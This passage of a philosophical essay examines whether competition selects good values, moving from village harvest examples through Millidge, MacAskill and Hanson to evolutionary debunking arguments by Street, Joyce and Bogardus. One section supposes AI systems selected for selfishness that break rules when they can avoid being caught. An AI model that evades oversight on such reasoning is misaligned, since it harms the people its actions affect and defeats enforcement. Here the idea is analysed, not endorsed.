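The unequal village would need a harvest about 4.4% larger to close the gap. If its harvest were only 1% larger, it would be the fitter village, but its people would still be worse off overall, at 13.91 per pair. Given enough time, competition between villages would then favour the worse convention.

An impartial standard need not favour equal shares between households. Suppose landowners' households have seven people each, tenants' have three, and each person's welfare is the square root of her own share. Total welfare is then higher under the 70/30 split (31.62) than under an equal split (30.96). The ranking depends on who eats the grain and how much they need it, and neither can be inferred from the village's total harvest.

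Outsiders matter even more. Suppose each village can bury its waste or tip it into the river with equal effort. For every landowner and tenant, one household lives downstream and harvests 36 sacks if the water is clean and 16 if it is foul.

| Division of the harvest | Waste | Welfare of landowner and tenant | Welfare of household downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | buried | 14.14 | 6.00 | 20.14 |
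| 70/30 | buried | 13.84 | 6.00 | 19.84 |
| 50/50 | tipped into river | 14.14 | 4.00 | 18.14 |
| 70/30 | tipped into river | 13.84 | 4.00 | 17.84 |

As long as the people downstream can't retaliate, all four kinds of village are equally fit, but the choice about waste affects total welfare nearly seven times as much as the choice about the harvest. If tipping waste saves any labour, the villages that do it are fitter. Competition could discourage tipping only if the people downstream belonged to the same competing group, such as a federation that lost wars when its members' harvests failed.

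### Does competition make people kind?

Much of what people admire helps them succeed within a group. Trust lets traders use agents overseas, and a reputation for fairness attracts partners. In a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge used this to argue that recognisable values might survive even in a world of very many competing AI systems.

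Millidge answers the worry, which he associates with Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, that fierce enough competition removes every value that doesn't help its holder to multiply, until only identical multipliers remain. He points out that plankton compete about as fiercely as anything can, yet they have not become a single type, because when one type becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it. Fierce competition also produced human beings. He thinks affection evolved because allies help each other in trouble, curiosity because explorers learn useful things, and anger because it leads people to punish cheats. Societies later turned such drives into ideas like duty, charity and justice, which they teach to the young because those ideas keep cooperation going. None of this seems to depend on being human, so he suggests that societies of AI systems could arrive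 at something similar.

He specified the conditions his argument requires. The parties need roughly equal power, something to gain from dealing with one another, good communication, and a memory of how others have behaved. Cheating has to be possible, or nobody would need values that guard against it. The parties must also be unable to work out exactly when cheating would benefit them. On his account, people obey a rule against stealing partly because calculating the consequences of each theft is too hard. He conceded that AI systems might not meet several of these conditions, since they might differ enormously in ability, read one another's internal states, merge, or calculate well enough to do without rules.

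Dora and Edith's wall shows why equal power matters. Dora helps to mend it because Edith would otherwise stop helping. If Dora could force Edith to work every season, Dora would get 7 each time by shirking instead of 5 by cooperating. Edith would get 2, and no threat she made could change Dora's mind.

In one of several replies to the talk, a reader accepted that social animals need drives that support cooperation, but thought evolution could have met that need in several ways. Other tool-using omnivores might have had social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. This repeats the argument from ties, which applies even if Millidge is right that competition produces cooperation.

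Another reader distinguished friendship from cooperation that lasts only while it is useful. Someone who helps an ally for what she gets in return will abandon him when that changes, however warmly she behaved before. Competition rewards the help and not the motive, as Ada and Bruno showed, so a world full of reliable cooperators might contain no friendship, or even anyone who could enjoy it. Another reader observed that companies keep agreements and protect their reputations, but that a world containing only companies would be dead.

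The bluntest reply was that no natural force systematically produces goodness, which its author connected with what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls deep atheism. Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who observed that thousands of animals were being eaten alive in the minute he took to compose one sentence. Natural selection adapted those animals well to their surroundings, but it has no tendency to reduce pain that doesn't affect reproduction.

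Weaker competition is not obviously better. Millidge argued that when competition relaxes, values drift, mostly for the worse. The blunt reply agreed that slack does not produce goodness by itself, but denied that competition does either. A more modest claim, also made in the discussion, is that competition can produce goodness in some circumstances and to some extent did so among humans. This seems right, but it rests on one case, which we judge by the values it gave us. Even in that case, people have mostly been good to others of similar power, and have treated other animals much worse.

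### Competition between AI systems

A more pessimistic argument starts from the same competition. Companies and armies adopt and copy the AI systems that perform best and drop the others, so something like natural selection acts on the systems. It may favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend harm. A system that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught, and will sometimes do worse for its owner. Selfish people are limited by their need for other people, but AI systems might eventually need people very little. They could also go through many generations in the time a parliament takes to debate what to do about the first. If the argument is right, it would not be enough for some developers to build considerate systems, because less considerate systems would displace theirs.

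The value of those extra options depends on enforcement. Suppose a company gains 10 by breaking a rule and pays a fine of 50 if an inspector notices. If inspectors notice one offence in ten, an unscrupulous system earns the company an average of 5 per offence. If they notice three in ten, each offence would lose the company 5 on average, so the unscrupulous system obeys the rule and has no advantage over a scrupulous one. Visible scruples can even be profitable, because customers will prefer a system they know won't cheat them. The secret handshake worked in a similar way.

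These remedies protect people who can impose fines or take their business elsewhere, but do little for anyone in the position of the households downstream. The argument also depends on the prediction that competition will override developers' and governments' decisions about which systems to copy. Darwinian theory doesn't establish that prediction and implies only that selection will follow if it is correct.

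### How bad norms survive

Many human societies have kept bad norms despite having had a long time to discard them. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell ask why people hold moral norms that seem pointless or harmful, and conclude that a norm's fitness is often a poor guide to whether it is valid.

Some norms benefit a group by harming or excluding others. Buchanan and Powell (2016) argue in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* that people develop a more exclusive morality when they grow up among signs of threat from outsiders. An earlier chapter of *The Evolution of Moral Progress* therefore describes inclusive morality as a luxury good, likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. If that is right, the households downstream can expect the least consideration when competition is hardest.

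Other norms look arbitrary because almost any norm would have served the same purpose. The biblical ban on simmering a young goat in its mother's milk may have kept the Israelites away from a rival Canaanite ritual, but a different ban might have marked the boundary just as well. Buchanan and Powell also suggest that some rules exist mainly to make obedience a habit, like parade-ground drills that soldiers never use in battle. Whichever of these equally fit norms a group adopts, its members lose some freedom but perhaps not much else.

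A norm can also outlast the conditions that made it useful. Herders in lawless country may need a reputation for answering insults with violence, because nobody else will protect their animals. Their descendants may still fight over insults long after police have begun to protect their property. This code of honour can be hard to give up because many of a community's other beliefs and customs depend on it.

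In a large society, a norm may survive because it serves the people who can enforce it. Colonial rulers designed criminal justice systems to protect their own power and property. According to Buchanan and Powell, many governments kept those systems after independence because they benefited the new elite. Such norms may eventually weaken the whole society, but this can take a long time.

Some norms persist without benefiting anyone. Footbinding in China apparently began among wealthy men who wanted to be sure their children were their own, and then spread to the general population. Once nearly everyone did it, binding a daughter's feet gave her no advantage over other girls, but a girl with unbound feet had much poorer marriage prospects. A family that hated the custom still did better by following it, so reformers set up societies whose members pledged to abandon it together. Duelling persisted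 in much the same way, even though many of the men who fought thought it absurd. People can also adopt harmful norms just by copying someone prestigious, such as a celebrity who opposes vaccination.

Buchanan and Powell conclude that the survival of a norm is not even prima facie evidence that it does something useful. That goes a little too far. A norm that has lasted for centuries has at least not destroyed everyone who held it, and we don't know that about a new norm. Several of their evolutionary explanations are also conjectures. And they openly assume a liberal point of view when they decide which norms are invalid, so a reader who thinks premarital sex is wrong would make a different list. But almost any impartial list would include footbinding, which lasted a very long time.

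### Should anyone restrain the competition?

If competition is such an unreliable guide, people might hold it back while they work out what is good. MacAskill suggested this in *What We Owe the Future*. He argued that faster growth or higher fertility doesn't make a society morally superior, and that if nobody intervenes, the ideologies that produce the most military power may suppress all the others. His ideal was a long reflection, a stable period, perhaps lasting centuries, in which people are safe from catastrophe and can debate what a flourishing society would be. They would do nothing irreversible, such as spreading to other stars, until it was over. In the meantime he favoured free speech, political experiments, and perhaps international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market.

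The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), replied that this remedy could bring about what MacAskill fears. He argued that values might stop changing either because one power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any departure from them, or because competition among many parties gradually makes the fittest values the most common. A body strong enough to restrain nations for centuries would be well placed to become such a power. Hanson accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but he expects them to converge much faster if people give central organisations the authority to regulate competition.

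Hanson also doubts that a takeover is likely otherwise. MacAskill worries that AI systems could be copied indefinitely and so preserve their rulers' values for ever. Hanson answers that firms, cities and nations can also live indefinitely, and their values change a great deal. Even software, which can be copied perfectly, stops working as the systems around it change. He suspects that many people who want to limit competition believe they already know the best values and worry that those values would lose, although he grants that MacAskill is less sure than that.

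Hanson says that MacAskill doesn't consider the danger posed by the regulators. This seems a little unfair, because one of the passages Hanson quotes describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people would have to lock in some institutions to stop someone from locking in everything. But describing the problem does not solve it, and Hanson is right that a great deal depends on who would do the restraining.

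The disagreement is largely about probabilities. Suppose that, on some impartial scale, unrestrained competition leads to values worth 50, restraint followed by successful reflection leads to values worth 90, and restraint by a power that imposes its own values leads to values worth 20. Restraint then has the higher expected value only if the chance of successful reflection is more than about 43%. Hanson would estimate a lower chance than MacAskill would, and he might also dispute the 90, since he doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past.

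When value systems are about equally fit, competition is slow to eliminate any of them, so they need little protection. Restraint matters most where the worse values are fitter. Sometimes a treaty would be enough, for instance if several civilisations were wasting resources in a race to settle the stars and all of them would rather go slower. But a civilisation that valued expansion for its own sake would have no reason to sign. If it could reach the next star slightly sooner by burning everything around the last one, a civilisation that wanted to live around those stars might be unable to keep up. Somebody would then have to stop the expanding civilisation by force, which again raises Hanson's question of who holds that force.

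### Would reflection lead to agreement?

A long reflection would be worth these risks only if people used it well. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would come to see what is good and want to promote it, in the sense of wanting to do whatever is best, even if it turns out to be something surprising. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would still want exactly that after learning that something else mattered more, doesn't have this motivation.

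Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, as they were for the civilisations that expanded first and spent their resources later, so people who agree on them may still have different ultimate goals. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter can work together to cure diseases. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to create lives of unbroken bliss with hardly any preferences, and the second might see little value in such lives.

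Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. Forethought's essay gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the United States government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so forced compliance was followed by sincere belief.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. They compare people to walkers who set off from the same place in different directions. If two paths differ by five degrees, the walkers are less than a metre apart after ten metres, but nearly nine miles apart after a hundred miles. This assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. Someone who believes in moral truth could say that the walkers can all see the same mountain and will get closer together as they approach it. The comparison therefore shows that present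 agreement is little evidence of agreement after more reflection, but it doesn't settle whether people's values would eventually converge.

Past moral progress is not much better as evidence that a fit value system will be good. Values in many countries have moved towards democracy and equality, and we approve because those are the values we ended up with. The movement might have been an accident of history. Or, as Cofnas argues, it might have resulted from changed circumstances, in which case it could stop when human labour is no longer worth much. Even where progress was real, it often happened because people suffering an injustice organised and protested. The roughly 200 million chickens that humans kill each day have no way to do this.

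Advanced AI might reduce moral disagreement by correcting factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which surely cause some of it. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. But people with different moral starting points could still disagree. They might end up further apart than they are now if they choose AI advisers with different training and personalities, or alter their own minds in different ways.

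For these reasons Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade. Suppose farmers and monument builders share 50 fertile valleys and 50 rocky ones, and each group starts with half of each kind. The farmers value a fertile valley at 3 and a rocky one at 1, and the builders do the reverse, so each group's valleys are worth 100 to it. If they swap so that the farmers have all the fertile valleys and the builders all the rocky ones, that value rises to 150 for each group, and neither has had to change the other's mind. But if the farmers think every monument is an abomination wherever it stands, the swap may be worth nothing to them.

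## Whether we can trust values that could have been otherwise

A farmer who thinks all monuments are abominations would probably admire them if he had grown up among the people who build them. If he realises this, he might not be troubled, since the language he speaks also depends on where he grew up. Or he might wonder whether monuments are as bad as he thinks. Philosophers disagree about which reaction is reasonable. They have mostly discussed how natural selection affects our values, but upbringing and custom raise the same problem.

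### The contingency challenge

The challenge can be set out in five steps:

1. We could easily have had a history that gave us moral beliefs incompatible with our own.
2. The moral facts would have been the same in that history.
3. We would have formed those beliefs by the same means and held them just as confidently.
4. We have no independent reason, meaning one that doesn't rest on the disputed beliefs, to think that our actual history was the better guide.
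5. So anyone who knows all this should be less confident of the beliefs that would have differed.

Lillehammer distinguishes this from what he calls the inflexibility challenge, that in some circumstances we would hold our beliefs even if they were false. A thermometer that shows 20 degrees in every room is inflexible. Another follows the temperature but reads five degrees too high if its maker happened to paint it blue, so its reading is contingent on the paint. A moral belief can also have one fault without the other. If every possible history of social animals led them to think they should care for their young, that belief would not be contingent, but they might hold it even if it were false.

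Equally fit value systems make the contingency challenge harder to answer. The usual reply to Darwin's hive example is that step 2 fails, because the bees' circumstances differ from ours and may justify different conduct. But suppose two valleys have the same soil, crops and population, and one splits the harvest equally while the other follows the 70/30 convention, which is equally fit. People in the two valleys disagree about a tenant who holds out for 50 sacks, not because their circumstances differ, but only because the valleys had different starting points.

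Suppose a visitor begins by thinking each rule equally likely to be the just one. She knows that about 60% of possible starting points lead to the equal split, and that they would do so whichever rule were just. When she learns that a valley has adopted the equal split, she multiplies the odds that it is just by 0.6/0.6 = 1. The odds stay the same, so the valley's conviction gives her no evidence about which rule is just. If valleys were twice as likely to adopt the equal split when it was just, the odds would have risen to two to one.

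This doubt has limits. Both valleys condemn stealing from the granary, and the tie doesn't make that belief less credible. Two rules can also be equally fit without having equally good reasons behind them. One valley may have debated its rule for a century and let the tenants speak, while the other never discussed its rule. Selection gives us no reason to think either valley is less reliable, but that difference might.

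### Street's dilemma and Joyce's pill

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) raises a broader challenge to realism about value, the view that some truths about what is good, or what we have reason to do, don't depend on any of our evaluative attitudes. On this view, cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it after full reflection.

Street begins by claiming that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that being helped is a reason to help in return. The view that being helped is a reason to harm the helper is just as conceivable, but it isn't common. Selection worked on basic tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and tendencies like these later influenced the judgements that people put into words. Street suggests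 that if we had evolved more like lions, men would often feel called on to kill children who were not their own, and the mothers would not hold it against them. Our considered moral views would presumably have been different too.

Realists must therefore explain how this influence is related to the independent moral truths they believe in. If they say there is no relation, then our values could match those truths only by luck, just as a boat left to the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. Street argues that careful reflection doesn't solve this problem, because people can only test some of their moral judgements against others. If selection distorted all of them, it also distorted the ones used for testing.

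The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Derek Parfit suggested that we might have been selected for our ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were for their speed. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks her own adaptive link account is a better scientific hypothesis. On her account, a moral judgement helped our ancestors by connecting a situation with a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who thought they should feed their children left more descendants because they fed them, whether or not the thought was true. This explanation doesn't need independent moral truths. It also explains why people tend to favour their own group, which is harder to explain with the tracking account if that favouritism is a mistake.

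Richard Joyce reached a different conclusion from similar premises in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). If you learn that your belief that Napoleon lost at Waterloo came from a pill that makes people believe it, you should stop relying on the belief until you find some evidence, but you shouldn't conclude that he won. Joyce thinks our moral beliefs are in the same position, because we can explain why we have them without assuming that any of them are true. Arithmetic is different because we can't explain why it helped our ancestors to believe that one lion and another make two without assuming that they do.

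Joyce uses evolution to cast doubt on our moral beliefs. Street finds such sweeping doubt far-fetched, so she keeps the beliefs and gives up realism. Joyce's argument also supposes that moral thinking itself is an adaptation, whereas Street's requires only that selection influenced what we value. Koon (2021) defends debunking arguments without assuming that we have a special mental faculty for morality. Koon argues that if morality evolved to promote cooperation, this itself suggests that our moral judgements are unreliable. The defence depends on calibrationism, roughly the view that our confidence in a judgement should match how reliable our evidence suggests we are.

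Street notes that her dilemma arises for any cause, Darwinian or not, that has influenced our values enough and explains them better than tracking does. In the two valleys, selection explains why each valley has a convention that wastes no grain, and the starting point explains which convention it has. It would be very hard to argue that the demands people happened to make in the first generation were a guide to justice.

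### Did selection track moral truth?

Some realists accept the tracking account. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to it fail and that realists can therefore resist the dilemma. The account looks most plausible if moral facts are natural facts, such as those about what enables people to live together, because animals that noticed such facts would do well.

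Street replies that this only moves the problem, because we would still have to decide which natural facts are the moral ones, and we can do so only by relying on moral judgements that selection has influenced. An ancestor who could tell which habits kept the peace had an advantage, but it is much harder to see how knowing that goodness consists in keeping the peace would have helped her.

Even if Artiga is right, the tracking account can't help with the tenant's case. Selection can lead a population towards a truth only if people who accept it do better than those who reject it. The two valleys do equally well, so selection between them favours neither view. The tracking account can therefore support only the beliefs they share, such as that theft is wrong.

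Selection inside each valley favours the local rule, because a landowner who demands 70 sacks in the equal valley gets nothing. A realist could say that selection tracked a local truth, and that a tenant should ask for 50 in one valley and 30 in the other. That would remove the conflict by making justice depend on custom. But people in the equal valley don't believe justice depends on custom, since they think the other valley's tenants are getting too little.

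### Third factors

Other realists accept that selection did not track moral truth, but deny that our moral beliefs could then be true only by luck. They propose a third factor that connects fitness with moral truth. David Enoch, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. If it is, our values point roughly towards good things, because selection made us value what helps us survive. Erik Wielenberg, in *On the Evolutionary Debunking of Morality* (2010), proposes mental capacities as the third factor. If any creature able to think that it has rights does have them, then everyone who believes she has rights is correct.

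In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) considers whether pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If so, selection happened to give us roughly the right values when it made us seek pleasure and avoid pain. If not, most of what we value is mistaken, and a realist should accept that. Skarsaune concludes that the Darwinian dilemma doesn't add to the realist's worries about moral knowledge in either case.

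The standard objection is that these replies rely on some of the moral beliefs they are meant to defend. Street's lion-like people could start from the premise that it is good for a man to kill his rival's children, observe that selection led them to value this, and conclude that their moral beliefs are reliable. Realists answer that nobody can check a basic way of forming beliefs without relying on it at some point. Scientists, for example, use their eyes to study eyesight. This is a fair answer to a demand for proof without assumptions, but the lion-like people could give the same answer, so it gives neither side a reason to think the other is wrong.

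Of the three factors, only Skarsaune's, pleasure and pain, can distinguish the two valleys' rules. If survival is good, both valleys have an equal claim to be right, because people survive equally well in each. If landowners and tenants all have rights, we still don't know how many sacks each has a right to. But a sack usually relieves more hardship in a poor household than in a rich one, so an impartial judge who cares about suffering will tend to favour the equal split. This gives the people of the unequal valley a reason to change their rule rather than trust it. Skarsaune's factor can therefore help us choose between equally fit rules, but it doesn't make it likely that we already have the better one.

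Street argues that even the badness of pain depends on our attitudes. Some patients report that after taking certain drugs they feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. If pain is just the sensation, it seems odd to say they still have a reason to stop it. If a sensation counts as pain only when the sufferer is inclined to avoid it, then its badness depends on an attitude. A realist could accept that dislike is part of what makes pain bad and still hold that disliked pain is bad whatever anyone believes about it, which would be enough to compare the valleys.

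### Truths that come with the concept

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, in *The Moral Fixed Points* (2014), argue that some moral claims are true because of the concepts they contain. One of their examples is that there is something wrong with killing a person for recreation. In their view, if a society saw nothing wrong with it, that society's rules would not be moral rules. So no history could have given us a morality that lacked these fixed points, and the contingency challenge doesn't apply to them.

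This may show less than it seems to. Suppose the lion people have a word that guides blame and shame as "wrong" does for us, but they apply it to different acts. Our concept may guarantee that recreational killing is wrong in our sense, but that doesn't settle whether to live by our concept or theirs. Street makes a similar point about two communities whose attitudes lead them to apply the word "good" to different things. They would be talking past each other, and no further standard would make either use better.

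T. M. Scanlon's "relaxed" realism also avoids the need for tracking. He holds that each subject has its own standards of truth, so claims about reasons don't have to match anything outside that subject. *Reason monolithism* (2023) accepts that this escapes the dilemma as Street formulated it, but argues that it faces another version. If two societies reason about what to do by different standards, we can ask why either set should count as the standards of the subject.

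Fixed points are by definition common to all moralities, so they can't settle what divides the two valleys. Claims general enough to follow from a concept are often too general to decide cases. Both valleys can agree that tenants should get what they deserve without agreeing on what that is. Sidgwick dismissed such empty principles as "sham axioms". Lillehammer adds that moral concepts themselves change with circumstances and history, so people who grew up with the 70/30 rule may mean something slightly different by "fair".

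### Would the doubt spread to everything?

In 1876, Sidgwick offered a quick answer to worries about the origins of conscience. All our faculties, including those we use for higher mathematics, are the outcome of a long development, so anyone who distrusts conscience for that reason should distrust everything else, including the theory of evolution. Lillehammer thinks this misses the point, because the worry is that our moral beliefs could too easily have been very different, not that they have a history. Beliefs about simple sums or nearby objects would have been much the same in most of our possible histories, because animals need them to get about.

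Sidgwick's answer has more recent versions. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a course handout, presents the common objection that Street's argument would also undermine realism about reasons for belief. Whether fossils are a reason to believe in evolution would then depend on our attitudes. Street says in a note that she thinks the dilemma does extend to reasons for belief, so she would not regard this as a refutation. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, a defence of Street, discusses Katia Vavova's charge that evolutionary debunking works only if it leads to scepticism about everything. The difficulty is what "independent" means in step 4. If we must set aside every belief that selection influenced before we check our reliability, we have no beliefs left to check it with.

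The version that starts from ties is less exposed to this objection. Someone who wrongly believes there is no tiger in the bushes may be eaten, so opposite beliefs about tigers are not equally fit. People in the two valleys need to set aside only the rule they disagree about, and they can test it against beliefs they share, such as the conviction that nobody should go hungry for no good reason. A debunker can still object that selection produced the shared convictions too, but that is Street's challenge again, and the tie does not strengthen it.

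Lillehammer recommends something like this for our moral beliefs in general. We start from the beliefs we have, then revise them in light of one another and of everything we learn about the world, including how we came to hold them. He doubts that this process could lead us to approve of torturing our neighbours for fun. He also points out that people who say irrelevant factors have influenced our beliefs rely on a view about which factors are morally relevant. When we say that the first generation's demands have nothing to do with justice, we are already making a moral judgement.

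He then returns to the bees. If the hive people would die out without killing their brothers, he thinks we might do best to withhold judgement. But if they could give up the killing and settle into another stable way of life, we could reasonably question their beliefs, because so much of the suffering would be unnecessary. Equally fit alternatives therefore make it harder to be sure that our own norms are right, but they also make it harder to defend a cruel norm such as footbinding as necessary for a society's survival, if the society could do just as well without it.

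### Does impartial benevolence escape?

Sidgwick thought that careful thinkers could see by reason alone that they ought to aim at their own good, and also that everyone's good matters equally. If these are truths like those of geometry, the hive people may have failed to discover them. But the two principles conflict whenever helping others requires a sacrifice that nothing will make up for. Sidgwick called this conflict the dualism of practical reason, and he never resolved it.

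In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use evolution to resolve the conflict between self-interest and impartial benevolence. They trust a moral intuition most if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers have reached it independently, and if no evolutionary or similar process explains it away. Concern for oneself and one's family fails the last test, because selection would produce it whether or not it was justified. They argue that selection would not favour equal concern for strangers on the other side of the world, so impartial benevolence passes. In their view, people recognised it through reason, which evolved because it was useful for other things.

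Street had already considered the idea that moral insight is a by-product of some other ability, as our talent for astrophysics must be. She thinks such a specialised ability is as unlikely to arise by accident as an eye. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that noticing that one's own pain is not unique takes only the general ability to reason. But a belief is not true just because selection doesn't explain it. For example, selection wouldn't explain a belief that one should scream at purple things, which is one of Street's examples of a judgement nobody makes. So the argument depends mostly on the other two tests, self-evidence and independent agreement. Impartial rules may also have a cultural explanation, since people prefer to trade with those who treat everyone alike. This explanation is less convincing for concern about people who can never give anything back.

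Guy Kahane's *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) answers de Lazari-Radek and Singer while granting most of their premises. Impartial benevolence requires us to give equal weight to everyone's good, so we have to know what is good for people. Like other utilitarians, de Lazari-Radek and Singer rely on the belief that suffering is bad. But selection explains that belief at least as easily as it explains favouritism towards one's children. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit favouritism, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and there is nothing left for benevolence to promote. If the belief about suffering can be defended, then an evolutionary explanation isn't enough to discredit a belief, and favouritism may survive too. Kahane concludes that utilitarians should avoid debunking arguments.

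This seems a serious problem for using evolution selectively, though not for benevolence itself, which people can support in other ways. If benevolence survives, it has an advantage over the other replies, because it can rank value systems that are equally fit. Combined with the belief that suffering is bad, it supports the equal split of the harvest. It is much less help with the villages that disagreed over whether Greta did wrong by mending Hugo's roof. The villagers care a great deal about which rule they follow, but the rules produced almost the same average payoff, so a benevolent judge would have little reason to prefer one.

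### Is contingency a kind of disagreement?

Telling someone "you just believe that because you grew up here" identifies a cause of their belief, which isn't always a reason to doubt it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because one remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. White doubts that learning what caused a belief does much to undermine it, beyond what disagreement already does.

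Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, shows that we can know something even if we could easily have believed otherwise. Suppose it is 1515 and your friend Copernicus has privately shown you his evidence that the earth goes round the sun. If you had been born elsewhere, you would have trusted other experts and believed that the sun goes round the earth. Your belief depends on an accident of birth, but you still know it is true, because the accident gave you better evidence than other people have.

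Bogardus thinks the worrying cases are those where we have no such advantage. If my thermometer reads 70 degrees and yours reads 80, it would be arbitrary for me to trust mine just because it is mine. It would be just as arbitrary if yours didn't exist but mine could easily have read 80 in the same room. His "Argument from Symmetry" applies this to morality. If we could easily have evolved to reach different moral conclusions by the same method, and we can't show that we are better placed than those possible versions of ourselves, we can't claim to know that our conclusions are right.

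The two valleys fit this argument closely. Neither had a Copernicus, and with a slightly different start, each would have ended up with the other's rule. Bogardus grants that disagreement with merely possible people may matter less than disagreement with real ones, but thinks it matters more the more easily it could have happened. Most of us would worry about a calculator that could easily have given a different answer to the same sum. Disagreement between equally fit value systems can be much closer to actual history than the remote case of the lion people.

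Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that if contingency gives us a reason to doubt our beliefs, it does so because of disagreement. He considers two difficulties and argues that his view can accommodate both. The first is that some troubling cases don't seem to involve any disagreement. The second is that if the reason for doubt comes entirely from disagreement, it is puzzling that learning about an arbitrary influence should matter to someone who already knows that others disagree.

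Suppose 500 people live in a valley, have never met an outsider, and take their unanimity as strong evidence that an equal split is just. Then a historian shows that they all inherited the rule from an accident in the first generation. Their agreement is weaker evidence than they thought, because they didn't reach it independently. This would be true even if nobody anywhere disagreed with them. Mogensen could reply that they are really worrying about the equally sensible people they might have been. Both explanations lead to similar advice, but the lack of independence explains more directly why the history matters, since it affects how much evidence their agreement provides.

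Bogardus offers two ways out of the Argument from Symmetry. Some philosophers think that reason lets us see certain moral truths directly, as we see that a sum is wrong, without relying on feelings that selection gave us. Others believe that God has revealed these truths. People in either position can think they are better placed to judge than those who disagree. These replies are unusual because they could apply to the disputed rule as well as to the values everyone shares. But landowners in the unequal valley may also feel they see directly that 70 sacks is just, and may cite a revelation of their own. At most one valley is seeing the truth, and people in either may find it very hard to tell which. Bogardus also thinks direct insight fits poorly with the view that science is our only basic source of evidence. On his account, people who hold that view must either accept an awkward theory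 of insight or give up moral realism.

### Views that accept more than one morality

Suppose a tenant from the equal valley moves to the unequal one and asks for 50 sacks, while her new landowner asks for 70. Their demands add up to more than the harvest, so neither gets anything. She thinks he is greedy, and he thinks she is breaking her side of a fair arrangement. Several philosophers have developed views on which there need not be a single correct rule, but these views differ on what the pair should do.

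Street favours antirealism and uses constructivism as her example. On the version she sketches, people have a reason to do something if they would still think so in reflective equilibrium, which they reach by making their judgements fit one another and the facts. People can therefore be wrong about their own values. If the landowner accepts the 70/30 rule only because he thinks tenants feel hunger less, he is mistaken by his own standards. But if both rules survive reflection, the tenant has good reason to hold out, the landowner has good reason to refuse, and neither is mistaken. They can still bargain, since both would rather have some grain than none.

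On this view, the origin of their values does not count against them, because there was never an independent truth that selection could have failed to track. The disadvantage is that the same defence is available to anyone whose values are coherent. A man who valued cruelty above everything, and still did after full reflection, would have no reason to stop being cruel. Lillehammer's confidence that reflection would not lead there may be justified "for beings like us", as he puts it, but it does not rule out other beings who would still value cruelty after reflection.

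In *Natural Moralities* (2006), David Wong thinks moralities exist to help people cooperate and to guide individuals towards worthwhile lives. These functions, together with human nature, rule out many possible moralities but leave more than one. An adequate morality must also be justifiable to the people it governs without relying on falsehoods. By this test, the 70/30 rule fails if the tenants accept 30 sacks only because someone has lied to them about what the landowners contribute. Otherwise both rules may be adequate, and a person who sees the merits of the other rule may feel less certain of her own. Wong recommends accommodation, a willingness to stay on constructive terms with people despite serious moral disagreement. For the tenant and the landowner, that might mean splitting the difference at 60 and 40. But accommodation is also a value, and a landowner who doesn't share it may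 just wait for the tenant to give in.

Philip Kitcher gives morality a more specific origin in *The Ethical Project* (2011). He thinks our ancestors began to make rules because they cared about one another too little or too unreliably to live together in peace. He counts moral change as progress when it remedies such failures better, and a moral claim as true if people would reach it through progressive changes and keep it through all later ones. Kitcher would have the tenant and the landowner discuss the harvest with everyone it affects, each trying to understand what the others need. If tenants' children go hungry while landowners' grain rots, they will probably favour the equal split. He accepts, though, that two traditions could each keep improving and never agree, because morality has acquired several functions that can conflict. There would then be no moral truth on the points where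 they differ.

Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser view selection more favourably in *Evolution and Moral Realism* (2017). They argue that moral thinking evolved partly to respond to facts about which practices support cooperation, so it has tracked those facts, though imperfectly. A moral rule is true, roughly, if it belongs to a set of norms that would produce high and stable gains from cooperation and distribute them appropriately. Both harvest rules use all the grain and are stable. If both sets of norms are close to the best available, each rule is correct as part of its own set, and a mixture of the two is worse than either. In that case, the newcomer should ask for 30 sacks, at least until enough people want to change the rule together.

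Much depends on what "appropriately" means. If it means only that the division is stable, then any lasting division counts as appropriate under the theory, including arrangements that tenants endure because they have no alternative. If it means that the division is fair, we need a standard of fairness from outside the theory, and people in the valleys disagree about what is fair. Street's question about the tracking account also applies here, since someone can agree about which norms produce the most cooperation and still ask why we should live by those norms.

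These views offer clearer guidance to people who need one another than to people who don't. The tenant and the landowner lose the whole harvest if they can't agree, so each has a reason to listen to the other. But a village that dumps its waste into the river needs nothing from the households downstream. Kitcher would include those households in the conversation because the waste affects them. Wong would expect the villagers to justify the dumping to them if the same morality governed both places. On Street's view, the villagers have a reason to stop only if something they already value gives them one.
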